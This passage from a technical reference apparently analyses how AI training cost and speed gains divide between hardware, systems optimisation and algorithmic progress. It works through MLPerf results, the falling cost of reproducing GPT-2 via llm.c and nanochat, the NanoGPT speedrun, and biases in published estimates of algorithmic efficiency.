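The interaction can be smaller than in the invented example, or even negative (a factor below 1). SemiAnalysis' H100 data form a similar square, with two number formats in place of two chips. Going from BF16 with January's code to FP8 with December's raised the speed 2.3-fold. Changing only the format raised it 1.7-fold with January's code and 1.5-fold with December's. The new code alone raised it 1.6-fold in BF16 but only 1.3-fold in FP8, so the two improvements partly overlapped and the interaction was 0.84.

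After round 5.0, NVIDIA nearly completed a comparison of old and new code on two chips, the H200 and the GB200. On a fine-tuning test with eight chips, further software changes cut the H200's time from about 24 minutes to 21.84 and the GB200's from 11.14 to 10.34. The GB200's lead was 2.16× before the changes and 2.11× after them, so it hardly matters whether the hardware or the software gain is measured first. MLCommons did not verify the later times, and the H200's earlier result came from round 4.1 rather than 5.0. The comparison is still a useful contrast with Llama 3.1 405B, where NVIDIA updated the code for only one of the chips.

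### Cells that nobody can fill

For Llama 3.1 405B, the missing measurement is the newest code on Hopper. That code can't run on Hopper unmodified because Hopper has no FP4 circuits. Emulating FP4 would show how accurate the result is, but it would be slower than ordinary FP8 training, so its speed wouldn't be a useful comparison.

Entering a speed of zero for the empty corner does not help either, because the Shapley split would then require dividing the new chip's speed by zero and taking the logarithm of zero, both of which are undefined. The opposite corner of the square can also be empty, as it is for FlashAttention-3 on the B200.

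A workable alternative is to define "new code" as the best code available for each chip on a given date, rather than as one particular program. Hopper's cell then contains its best FP8 result at the time of round 5.1. That result could exist, but NVIDIA reused its earlier entry, so an analyst has to assume a value:

| Assumed gain for Hopper since round 5.0 | Hardware's factor, by order | Shapley value for hardware | Shapley value for software |
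|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 or 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 10%, as for the H200 in fine-tuning | 2.2 or 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 44%, the same as for the GB200 | 2.2 in both orders | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The third assumption is unlikely to hold because much of the GB200's gain presumably came from FP4. A range of 2.5 to 2.7 for hardware therefore seems reasonable if the analyst accepts the Shapley convention and the new definition of code.

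This definition also has a weakness, because the best code available for a chip depends on how much work engineers have put into it, and vendors move their engineers to the products they are trying to sell. If Hopper's performance improved little after mid-2025, that may be because few people were still optimizing code for it. In that case, the analyst would credit the new chip with an advantage that came from neglect of the old chip's code.

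The GB200's 2.2-fold lead with the old code also includes some software re-optimisation. In round 5.0, NVIDIA had already tuned its matrix library for the GB200, changed how it divided the model to suit the 72-chip racks, and sped up the backward pass of attention by 1.3×. Isolating the chip's effect would require running the Hopper program unchanged on the GB200, and NVIDIA has not published such a test.

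Even this tuned code seems to have suited the GB200 less well than the old code suited Hopper, because it used a smaller share of the chip's peak speed. It ran at 1,960 teraFLOP/s, which is 39% of the GB200's FP8 peak. If the Hopper chips did the same work in 269 minutes, they averaged about 880 teraFLOP/s, or 45% of their peak. This estimate is plausible, since SemiAnalysis measured 43% for the same model on H100s. The FP8 peak rose 2.5-fold from Hopper to the GB200, while the training speed per chip rose 2.2-fold in the first round.

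### Solvers and chess engines

Researchers in other parts of computing have made similar comparisons for much longer. Solvers are programs that find the best solution to a problem with many constraints, such as a factory schedule. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared solvers from the start and end of that period. They estimated that computers had become about 20 times as fast, and that better algorithms gave a further speedup of about 9 times for linear problems and about 50 times for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Together, these gains made solvers about 180 times as fast on the first kind of problem and about 1,000 times as fast on the second.

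Multiplying the factors in this way ignores any interaction between them. This is easier to defend for solvers than for AI training, because most solvers run on general-purpose processors, and an old program usually runs faster on a new machine without being rewritten. But this study is also missing some speedup ratios, because modern solvers need only seconds for many problems that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time. Koch and colleagues warn that their averages therefore considerably understate algorithmic progress.

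Chess provides an example of new code on an old chip. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring Hardware Overhang*, estimated that a modern version of the chess program Stockfish would match Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. However, Hippke also found that chess programs based on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow machines than traditional ones do. Their gains from better software therefore depend more on the hardware, and a split between hardware and software gains based on traditional programs would not apply to them.

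*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) cites a 2013 review by Katja Grace that covered several such fields. Grace found that algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the total improvement. These studies help check claims that hardware or software alone produced nearly all the gains, but they are weak evidence about AI training, where code depends much more closely on the chip.

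Brundage also notes that faster chips let researchers run more experiments, some of which lead to better algorithms. The four-cell comparison can't capture this link because it measures the effects of each improvement, not its causes. If a team discovers a method on new chips and it works equally well on old ones, the comparison assigns the whole gain to software, even though the team might not have found the method without the new hardware.

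### Improvements that come only with new machines

Economists make a related distinction between embodied and disembodied technical change. Embodied change, such as a faster loom, reaches users only when they buy new machines, as in a model that Robert Solow published in 1960. Disembodied change, such as a better way of organising workers around existing looms, also raises the output of machines that people already own.

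In the invented example, the 1.5× gain from the new chip is embodied, and the 1.1× gain from code that also helps the old chip is disembodied. The remaining 1.82× comes from software, but economists would count it as embodied because only owners of the new chip can benefit from it. Embodied change is then 2.7× (1.5 × 1.82), the same as the hardware gain when the code is updated first.

This division is the most useful for estimating how quickly cheaper training will spread. Any team can get the disembodied 1.1× gain as soon as someone releases the code, but the 2.7× gain spreads only as fast as companies replace their chips. The opposite order is more informative for estimating how much engineering work the gain required, because a company that installed the new chips but kept its old code would get only 1.5×.

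## Worked example: the falling cost of training GPT-2

GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter language model OpenAI released in 2019, is a good test of the cost formula because engineers have since matched its ability more than once and published their costs. Most of the data comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), from his nanochat project, he puts OpenAI's cost at 32 devices × 168 hours × $8 per device-hour, or about $43,000. In 2024 he matched GPT-2 with llm.c, a compact training program, in 24 hours on eight H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* gives the rent as $28 an hour. In January 2026 nanochat, his next project, needed 3.04 hours on eight H100s at $24 an hour, or $73. In a note that Willison quotes, Karpathy says the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold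 a year.

The table applies the cost formula to all three runs. The figures marked "about" depend on how much text GPT-2 processed during training, which OpenAI never published.

| | 2019 (GPT-2) | 2024 (llm.c) | January 2026 (nanochat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 32 TPU v3 devices | 8 H100s | 8 H100s |
| Hours | 168 | 24 | 3.04 |
| r (per device-hour) | $8.00 | $3.50 | $3.00 |
| P (16-bit teraFLOP/s per device) | 420 | 989 | 989 |
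| F (FLOP) | about 9 × 10²⁰ | about 3 × 10²⁰ | 4.33 × 10¹⁹ |
| U | about 11% | about 44% | 50% |
| Cost | $43,008 | $672 | $73 |

The 2019 column is the least reliable. The model card on Hugging Face confirms that OpenAI used 256 TPU v3 cores but notes that OpenAI did not disclose the training time. Karpathy took the 168 hours from a Reddit thread. The number of devices is also easy to get wrong. Karpathy writes of 32 "chips", while *Nanochat*, a third-party guide by programmerraja, lists 256 TPUs. Weights & Biases' *Pretraining a 124 M Parameter GPT 2 Language Model* mentions that the TPU v3 Google rented out had eight cores, so 256 cores make 32 devices, each with four chips. An analyst who took "32 chips" literally and used the peak of a single chip would calculate a utilisation of 44% instead of 11% and conclude that training code had not improved at all by 2024.

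### From $43,000 to $672

The researcher Hans Gundlach divides the fall in cost between 2019 and 2024 into three factors. He estimates that hardware price-performance rose about 10-fold and that Karpathy's run needed about a third of the FLOP. If GPT-2 cost $50,000 to train, the top of his range, these two factors would bring the cost down to about $1,670. Karpathy's run cost $672, which leaves a further 2.5-fold reduction to explain. If GPT-2 cost $43,000, the remaining factor is 2.1. Gundlach settles on roughly 2.25 and attributes it to better utilisation and other gains that don't reduce FLOP.

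His hardware factor compares a TPU v3 device, with 420 teraFLOP/s for $8 an hour, with an H100 that has 1,979 teraFLOP/s for $3.44 an hour. That is an 11-fold improvement in throughput per dollar. But 1,979 appears to be the H100's 16-bit peak with structured sparsity, which ordinary training cannot use. (It is also the chip's dense peak in FP8, but llm.c trained in BF16.) With the dense 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s and the $3.50 that Karpathy paid, price-performance rose only 5.4-fold:

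| Cause | Gundlach's factors | With the dense peak |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 10× | 5.4× |
| Fewer FLOP | 3× | 3× |
| Utilisation (whatever is left) | 2.25× | 4.0× |
| Hardware's share on a logarithmic scale | 55% | 41% |

Using the wrong entry from a data sheet therefore means attributing to hardware a factor of almost 2 that came from software. Calculating utilisation helps catch this error. If llm.c did 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 24 hours, it used 44% of the dense peak or 22% of the sparse one. SemiAnalysis measured 34% to 54% in BF16 on H100s in the same year, so 44% is about what we would expect from a carefully written program, while 22% would be surprisingly low.

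The 5.4-fold hardware gain is partly a price effect. An H100 is 2.4 times as fast as a TPU v3 device and cost 2.3 times less to rent, so nearly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale came from the lower rent. OpenAI may also have paid less than Google's list price. Much of the fall in the hourly bill, from $256 to $28, came from renting a smaller machine, although Tom's Hardware cites that fall in naming the switch to eight H100s as the main reason for the savings. Karpathy's eight H100s together had only 59% of the peak speed of OpenAI's cluster, but they finished training in a seventh of the time.

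The FLOP estimate for GPT-2 is even less certain than the hardware factor. OpenAI's training text took up 40 gigabytes, which Epoch AI converts to about 8 billion words, or 10.7 billion tokens. OpenAI passed over this text several times but never said how many. Gundlach assumes about 10 passes, or 100 billion tokens, which is also Karpathy's figure. Epoch AI considers 12 the most likely number, but its average over all plausible values is about 20. Gundlach thinks that the total could be three times higher or lower than he assumes. The table shows what happens to the split:

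| Passes | Tokens | Gain from fewer FLOP | Utilisation in 2019 | Gain in utilisation (dense peak) | Gain in utilisation (sparse peak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 3 | 33 billion | none | 4% | 11.9× | 5.9× |
| about 10 | 100 billion | 3.0× | 11% | 4.0× | 2.0× |
| 12 | 128 billion | 3.8× | 14% | 3.1× | 1.5× |
| 20 | 213 billion | 6.4× | 24% | 1.9× | 0.9× |
| about 28 | 300 billion | 9.0× | 33% | 1.3× | 0.7× |

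In every row, the gain from fewer FLOP multiplied by the gain in utilisation, measured against the dense peak, is about 12. OpenAI's bill and the peak speed of its devices don't depend on the assumed token count, so a higher count implies that GPT-2 needed more FLOP and that the devices ran closer to their peak. The total software gain is therefore much better known than its split between algorithmic progress and systems optimisation.

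Gundlach rejects token counts as high as 20 passes because they imply that everything apart from hardware and FLOP got worse (the 0.9 in the last column). With the dense peak, the same count gives a 1.9-fold improvement, which is quite plausible. So the sparse figure inflated the hardware gain and made Epoch AI's average look impossible.

Nobody seems to have run llm.c's methods on TPU v3 devices, so the interaction term has no measured value. The calculation in effect changes the chips first and assumes the old code would have kept its 11% utilisation on an H100. That assumption is doubtful, given how poorly FlashAttention-2 ran on the H100 without a rewrite.

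### From $672 to $73

Between the llm.c run and nanochat, the chip and the number of chips stayed the same, so P drops out of the comparison. nanochat also records its own FLOP and training time, which makes the 2026 column much firmer than the other two. The run in nanochat's *Leaderboard* did 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 10,949 seconds, which is 50% of the dense BF16 peak of eight H100s. The 9.2-fold fall in cost then divides as follows:

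| Cause | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rent ($3.50 to $3.00) | 1.2× | 7% |
| Utilisation (about 44% to 50%) | 1.1× | 6% |
| Fewer FLOP | 6.9× | 87% |

If Karpathy's 2024 run trained on 30 billion tokens instead of the 33 billion implied by Gundlach's factor of 3, the gain from fewer FLOP is 6.2-fold and the gain in utilisation is 1.3-fold. With either token count, algorithms and data account for most of the reduction.

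nanochat used fewer FLOP than llm.c because it trained on fewer tokens and spent fewer FLOP on each. It took 16,704 training steps of 524,288 tokens each, or 8.8 billion tokens, about a quarter as many as llm.c, and used a little over half as many FLOP per token. Muon, an optimiser that adjusts the model's weight matrices more effectively than the usual method, helped the model learn from fewer tokens. Karpathy also limited most attention layers to the last 1,024 tokens, which reduces the FLOP per token, and added about 150 million parameters that the model only looks up, which adds almost no FLOP.

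But the two runs passed different tests. The 2024 model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. nanochat beat GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. Karpathy trained the 2024 model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and Gundlach suspects that this text may resemble HellaSwag more than GPT-2's training text did. If the 2024 model would have failed to match GPT-2 on CORE, doing so would have cost more than $672 in 2024, and more of the total reduction would have come after that year. This problem doesn't affect the 600-fold total, because GPT-2 and nanochat both have CORE scores.

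CORE is also noisy. Karpathy later trained one version of nanochat seven times with identical settings, and the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Three of the seven scored below GPT-2's 0.2565. The $73 run scored 0.2585, so its margin over GPT-2 was much smaller than the variation between identical runs.

The choice of rental price affects the measured cost reduction more than most of the engineering does. According to nanochat's documentation on Mintlify, the same run costs about $20 on spot instances, which are spare machines that a cloud company can take back at short notice. At that price, the reduction since 2019 would be about 2,000-fold instead of 600-fold, without any further technical progress.

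### What depended on the H100

nanochat uses FlashAttention-3 on Hopper chips and falls back to PyTorch's standard attention code on others. Its first version used FlashAttention-2. Judging by the model's dimensions, attention takes roughly a tenth of its FLOP, and the estimate in an earlier section for a model like that was a 13% faster run. This would be about the same size as the whole rise in utilisation since 2024, but the 2024 figure is too rough for the match to mean much. The new kernel also makes the limited attention windows efficient, so an algorithmic change that saves FLOP on paper may save less time on a chip that can't run the kernel.

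FP8, the other feature that needed the new chip, was not used in the $73 run. Karpathy added it four days later, and training time fell from 3.04 hours to 2.91, a reduction of only 4.3% even though FP8 has twice the peak throughput. Blockchain News' *FP8 Training Reduces GPT-2 Training Time to 2.91 Hours with H100 GPUs* reports Karpathy's explanation that FP8 made training about 7.3% faster before accounting for its effect on quality. The model learns slightly less from each FP8 step, so part of the time saved goes to extra training. The comparison is also imperfect because the FP8 run used a deeper model and fewer tokens per parameter.

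Larger models gain more from FP8. In PyTorch's tests on eight H100s, FP8 with one scaling factor per array trained Llama 3 8B 25% faster than BF16, though that figure doesn't account for any loss of quality. Lockwood notes in *low precision training* that speedups on the H100 also vary widely between scaling methods. Dividing nanochat's costs by the FP8 peak would therefore have attributed a doubling of price-performance to the chip, when the actual saving was 4.3%.

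Most of the other changes would also work on an A100. The documentation describes eight A100s as only "slightly slower", which seems optimistic. At the same 50% utilisation, their lower peak throughput would stretch the run to almost ten hours. A timed run on A100s would cost very little and would show how much of nanochat's improvement depends on Hopper chips.

### Later records

The nanochat leaderboard continued after January. The table prices each record at $24 an hour, so that only changes in training time affect the cost:

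| Date (2026) | Hours | Cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | First record |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | FP8 |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | Twice as much text per training step |
| 3 March | 2.02 | $48 | New training text |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by an AI research agent |

The new training text was NVIDIA's ClimbMix dataset. It made training 1.4 times as fast, although the model also had fewer layers than the previous record holder and other small edits may have helped. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. An AI agent set the final record in the table. It experimented on a smaller model without human involvement, and its changes cut the larger model's training time by 11%.

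In six weeks, the cost therefore fell another 1.7-fold on the same chips at the same rent. programmerraja's guide lists a still later record of 1.65 hours, which would cost $40, but no second source seems to confirm it. (The guide says $48, which fits the 2.02-hour record better.)

### Byrnes's split of the 600-fold reduction

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) suggests a rough breakdown of the whole cost reduction up to the $73 run. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to optimisations (roughly what this reference calls systems optimisation) and 8 to better data, which multiply to 600. He stresses that he is not an expert and did not check the numbers in detail.

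We can check part of this against the runs themselves. They don't separate algorithms from data, so the comparison combines those two factors:

| Cause | Byrnes | If GPT-2 read 100 billion tokens | If GPT-2 read 190 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 6× | 6.3× | 6.3× |
| Algorithms and data | 40× | 21× | 39× |
| Utilisation | 2.5× | 4.5× | 2.4× |

Byrnes's hardware factor is close to the one from the runs, even though he calculated it by compounding Epoch AI's trend of 30% a year over seven years. His other factors fit well if OpenAI made about 18 passes over its training text, which is near Epoch AI's average. If Gundlach's figure of 10 passes is right, more of the gain came from utilisation.

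Only nanochat's FLOP, time and utilisation are measured among these numbers. The hardware factor comes from published peaks and prices, and dividing the total by it leaves about 94 for software. Splitting that 94 between FLOP and utilisation requires a guess about how many tokens GPT-2 was trained on, and splitting the FLOP part into 5 for algorithms and 8 for data is also guesswork. Byrnes argues for the large data factor because OpenAI collected GPT-2's text by following links from Reddit, while nanochat was trained on carefully selected educational pages and then tested on knowledge and reasoning. That makes a large effect likely, but it doesn't show that the factor is 8 rather than, say, 4.

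Gundlach's estimates for 2019 to 2024 suggest a smaller role for the text itself. He thinks higher-quality text improved efficiency about 2- to 4-fold, and that OpenAI could have saved a lot more by collecting more text instead of repeating the same text many times. Analysts could count the saving from less repetition as better data or as a better training method, depending on their definitions. The gain also depends on model size. Karpathy's replication of the largest GPT-2 needed 3 to 4 times fewer tokens than Gundlach assumes for the original, but his replication of the smallest one needed about 10 times fewer.

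### The NanoGPT speedrun

nanochat took many of its improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024. Participants train a small language model on eight H100s and try to reach a fixed loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as quickly as possible. The starting point was Karpathy's llm.c version of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records from 36 contributors by March 2026. Together they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

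The contest fixes the chips, so any gain must come from fewer FLOP or faster execution. Gundlach used AI models to estimate each record's FLOP from its code and logs. He found that FLOP fell almost as fast as training time and that everything else contributed only about 1.1-fold between 2024 and 2026. The project's own summary, copied on Trendshift, provides a simple check on the early records. Training time fell 15-fold, from 45 minutes to 3, while the number of tokens fell 13.7-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, so the chips processed tokens only about 1.1 times as fast. The FLOP per token also changed somewhat, so this agrees only approximately with Gundlach's estimate. On a second track with a larger model, Gundlach found a wider gap between the fall in FLOP and the fall in training time.

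Systems optimisation can matter more than this contest suggests, because the starting code, llm.c, already used FlashAttention and merged small operations into larger kernels. The smallest GPT-2 takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train on 10 billion tokens, so a 45-minute run on eight H100s has a utilisation of about 35%. Full utilisation would have made the run only 2.9 times as fast in BF16. Typical 2019 code would have left much more room for improvement, as the 2- to 4-fold gain in utilisation before 2024 suggests.

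The 1.1-fold figure is also a net result. METR credits a 30% speedup to a switch to FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing efficient attention code, and Byrnes cites a 9% gain from installing a newer version of PyTorch. Together, these would give a 1.4-fold gain. Part of the gain from FlexAttention may have come from skipping arithmetic, but other changes probably lowered utilisation. Muon, for example, adds arithmetic at every step that the model doesn't require. Engineers then have to optimise the code again to restore utilisation, and a comparison of FLOP and time at the start and end misses that work.

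More importantly, every record was set on the same generation of chips, the H100. It had been on the market for about two years when the contest began, and NVIDIA and others had already written good kernels for it. The contest therefore doesn't show how much code has to change when a new chip arrives, or how much of the new chip's speed depends on that code. The model is also small enough to fit on one chip, so the contest leaves out most of the work of dividing a large model among thousands of chips.

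Execution speed accounts for much more of the gain in other comparisons. METR cites Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware since the original GPT-2, while Gundlach puts the reduction in cost at about 75-fold. Both find that the FLOP needed fell about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. That leaves roughly 17- to 26-fold for other improvements in Whitfill's estimate and only 2- to 3-fold in Gundlach's. Whitfill includes the use of FlashAttention and the switch from 32-bit numbers to BF16, which looks like a software gain on fixed hardware. Gundlach divides by the 16-bit peaks of both chips, so the benefit of the shorter format is already counted as hardware. The two estimates differ mainly in the code and number format they start from.

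### What another 1% costs

METR has also estimated how much human work the speedrun's gains required. Two prolific contributors reported spending an average of 24 hours on each of six records, which together saved 9.8% of the training time, or about 14 hours per 1%. An AI model's estimates of the effort behind every record since January 2025 came to 10 hours per 1%, but its estimates for the six records were about 37% too low, and correcting for this gives 16 hours. At $150 an hour, each further 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

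METR calls the estimate highly uncertain. The figure leaves out the research papers that inspired some of the ideas. It also excludes the cost of chips, which was only $3,000 to $4,000 for each of the two contributors. One contributor put his background thinking and discussion at about 500 hours over a year, none of which counts towards individual records. Surprisingly, the price of a 1% gain hardly changed as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. A 1% gain had cost only about $200 during the first 18 records, when contributors could mostly adopt existing methods.

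AI agents have so far done less well at this stage of the contest. METR let six models work on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for the models and the chips. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved real gains of about 1.5% and 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about half of those gains, and considered many of the rest too closely tuned to the exact target. Newer versions of both models have since come out. Still, the contrast with the 11% that an agent found in nanochat suggests that the gains depend heavily on how much optimisation people have already done.

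At $2,500 per 1%, an improvement pays for itself once a developer spends more than $250,000 on training runs that use it. That would take about 3,400 runs of nanochat at $73 each. On a $100 million training run, a 1% saving is worth $1 million, if the improvement still works at that size. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of its improvements probably won't. Muon has worked at much larger sizes, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it.

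## What published estimates of algorithmic progress include

Few forecasters have time to reconstruct a case like GPT-2, so most take an annual rate of algorithmic progress from a published study. A study of image classifiers implies that the FLOP needed for a given ability fall 1.7-fold a year. The best-known study of language models puts the rate at about 3-fold, and a study of more recent models puts it at 16- to 60-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also notes that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. Some of this disagreement is about algorithms and data, but some comes from hardware and systems gains inadvertently included in the estimates.

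### Counting FLOP from the model and its data

The cleanest of these estimates is Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain for image classifiers over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. They mostly retrained public versions of each model, and multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images and the number of passes needed to match AlexNet. The calculation doesn't use chip type or training time, so hardware and systems optimisation can't affect the result.

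The count also shows how each model saved FLOP. EfficientNet, the most efficient classifier in 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass. The earlier GoogleNet needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but 2.6 times as many FLOP per pass. Using fewer FLOP does not always reduce the cost, as the early approximate versions of attention showed.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), relied mainly on results that other researchers had published. They collected more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 and could use about 231 of them, all tested on one of three standard collections of text. They then fitted variants of this formula:

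**loss = A / (N × gᵗ)ᵃ + B / (D × hᵗ)ᵇ**

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since a base year. The other values come from the fit. A year of progress has the same effect on the loss as multiplying the parameters by g and the tokens by h. Since training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, the annual gain is g × h.

The team compared about 90 variants and estimated that the FLOP needed to reach a given loss halve roughly every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year that is usually rounded to 3-fold. The interval runs from 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's own summary gives a narrower interval of 5 to 14 months (5.3- to 1.8-fold), but the wider one reflects updated data. Because the FLOP are calculated from N and D, the estimate needs no assumptions about chips or utilisation.

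In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) applied the same 6 × N × D rule to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro after allowing for training compute, release period and developer. Reaching a given score would have taken 7.5 times as much compute in the first period, which ended in September 2023, as in the last, which began in July 2024. That is a reduction of about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods. For closed models such as GPT-4.5, N and D were presumably estimates.

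Both studies count a FLOP the same in every number format. Switching from BF16 to FP8 therefore doesn't change measured efficiency unless the rounding harms learning. If it does, training needs more tokens, which the studies measure as slightly worse algorithms.

### Following the most efficient models

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, MIRI identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a trend line to these records. The compute figures come from Epoch AI, and the ability scores come from the Intelligence Index, a combined test score from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On the median trend line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the trends, with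 weights chosen by judgement, gives a fall of about 60-fold a year. MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Much of the gap between 3-fold and 60-fold may come from following record holders instead of averages. In data from Mertens and colleagues, which cover the same models and count FLOP the same way throughout, average efficiency rose 7.5-fold, while the least compute any major developer used to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Over roughly two years, those two declines equal about 7-fold and 90-fold per year.

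Some record holders learned from the output of a larger model, a method called distillation, and analysts normally leave out the larger model's training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the compute. Selecting the lowest compute estimate also tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated.

Short intervals make such errors much worse. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, gives an extreme case in a February 2026 survey for Epoch AI's newsletter. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. Ho dismisses this as an outlier, but even a 1.5-fold error in one model's compute becomes a 130-fold error in the annual rate when the two models are a month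 apart, compared with 1.2-fold when they are two years apart.

Ho's own best guess in the survey is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This covers all training compute, including post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. The studies behind it mostly reflect pre-training, because developers publish little about the compute they use afterwards. Ho cites a later study by his own group that produced 6-, 10- or 20-fold, depending on the method. He also cites a comparison of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, two OpenAI models with similar training compute, that suggests 2- to 5-fold. The 10-fold figure is a judgement based on all of this, and Ho writes that it might change from one day to the next.

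### When training compute comes from chip time

A count of FLOP should exclude utilisation, but developers of closed models rarely publish enough to count them. The alternative is to start from the hardware:

**FLOP = number of chips × time × peak throughput × utilisation**

*Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's database of models, describes both methods and favours counting operations where possible, because the hardware method usually requires an assumption about utilisation. It gives typical utilisation as 30–50% for large training runs. Epoch AI's older guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, suggests 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks.

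OpenAI's image model ImageGPT is an example of how the method works. OpenAI disclosed about 2,500 V100-days of training but no number format. Epoch AI assumed FP16, which has a peak of 125 teraFLOP/s on a V100, and 30% utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The final figure doesn't show that two of its four inputs, the peak speed and the utilisation, rest on guesses about how the training system ran.

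The documentation gives no figure for how many models rely on this method, but the database records the method used for each model, so an analyst can filter the entries. Many of the best-performing models have no published size, so the problem is probably greater in studies of the frontier than in studies of open models.

An assumed utilisation can turn systems optimisation into algorithmic progress. Suppose true utilisation rises from 30% to 45% between two runs, while an analyst assumes 37.5% for both:

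| | Earlier run | Later run | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip time × peak (FLOP) | 3.33 × 10²⁴ | 0.56 × 10²⁴ | 6× |
| True utilisation | 30% | 45% | |
| True FLOP | 1.00 × 10²⁴ | 0.25 × 10²⁴ | 4× |
| FLOP assuming 37.5% | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 0.21 × 10²⁴ | 6× |

The analyst overestimates the first run's compute by 1.25× and underestimates the second's by 1.2×. Together, these errors overstate algorithmic progress by 1.5×, because the whole improvement in utilisation is counted as algorithmic gain. Assuming any other constant utilisation would give the same error, since the constant cancels when the analyst divides one run's compute by the other's.

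Over a long period, this error is modest. In a study of the largest training runs, Epoch AI had utilisation figures for 22 models, and their utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2). Correcting a 3-fold annual rate for this rise leaves 2.7-fold, and the rise is too small to explain a rate of 60-fold. Epoch AI also estimates missing values from comparable models of a similar period instead of using one constant for all years, which should reduce the error.

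Assuming the same utilisation for two training runs can also understate algorithmic progress. Meta's Llama 3 405B run reached 41% utilisation on H100s, while Beam reached 21% on the newer B300s, so the assumption would understate algorithmic progress between them by almost 2×. Because engineers need time to re-optimise for a new chip, the assumption can hide algorithmic progress just after the chip's launch and exaggerate it while they are catching up.

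Assuming the wrong number format has a similar effect. An H100 running in FP8 at 40% utilisation delivers about 790 teraFLOP/s. If the analyst assumes BF16 at the same utilisation, the estimate is about 395, which halves the model's estimated training FLOP. Comparing that estimate with an earlier BF16 run then overstates algorithmic progress by a factor of two. In practice, FP8 runs usually have lower utilisation, so the error is smaller. With SemiAnalysis' figures for December 2024 (54% in BF16 and 39.5% in FP8), using the BF16 peak throughput and utilisation for an FP8 run causes an error of 1.5×.

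Training compute estimates can be less certain for older models. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100. Its developers reported neither the number format nor whether they used the chip's matrix units, which leaves a fourfold uncertainty in the training compute. When developers do report a format, classification errors seem to be rare. An AI system that sorts models by format for the database was wrong in 4% of 192 test cases.

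Sometimes even the hardware is unknown, and Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For leading models from 2024, it compared them with models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Using these estimates to measure efficiency would largely recover the efficiency that Epoch AI had assumed. In its documentation, Epoch AI warns analysts to exclude such entries when they study the relationship between compute and benchmarks. Its general error margins are threefold in either direction for "confident" entries, tenfold for "likely" ones and 31-fold for "speculative" ones, which include GPT-4.

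### Dividing falling prices by a hardware trend

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) base their estimate on what users pay to run models, so it concerns inference, not training. They multiplied token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on three tests of science, mathematics and programming. Among the models with the best scores for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

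Some of this fall in prices came from shrinking profit margins. To exclude that effect, the team looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and offer to customers, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the chips. They then divided the price decline by a hardware trend from Rahman (2024). This left a decline of about 3-fold a year, which they interpret as algorithmic progress.

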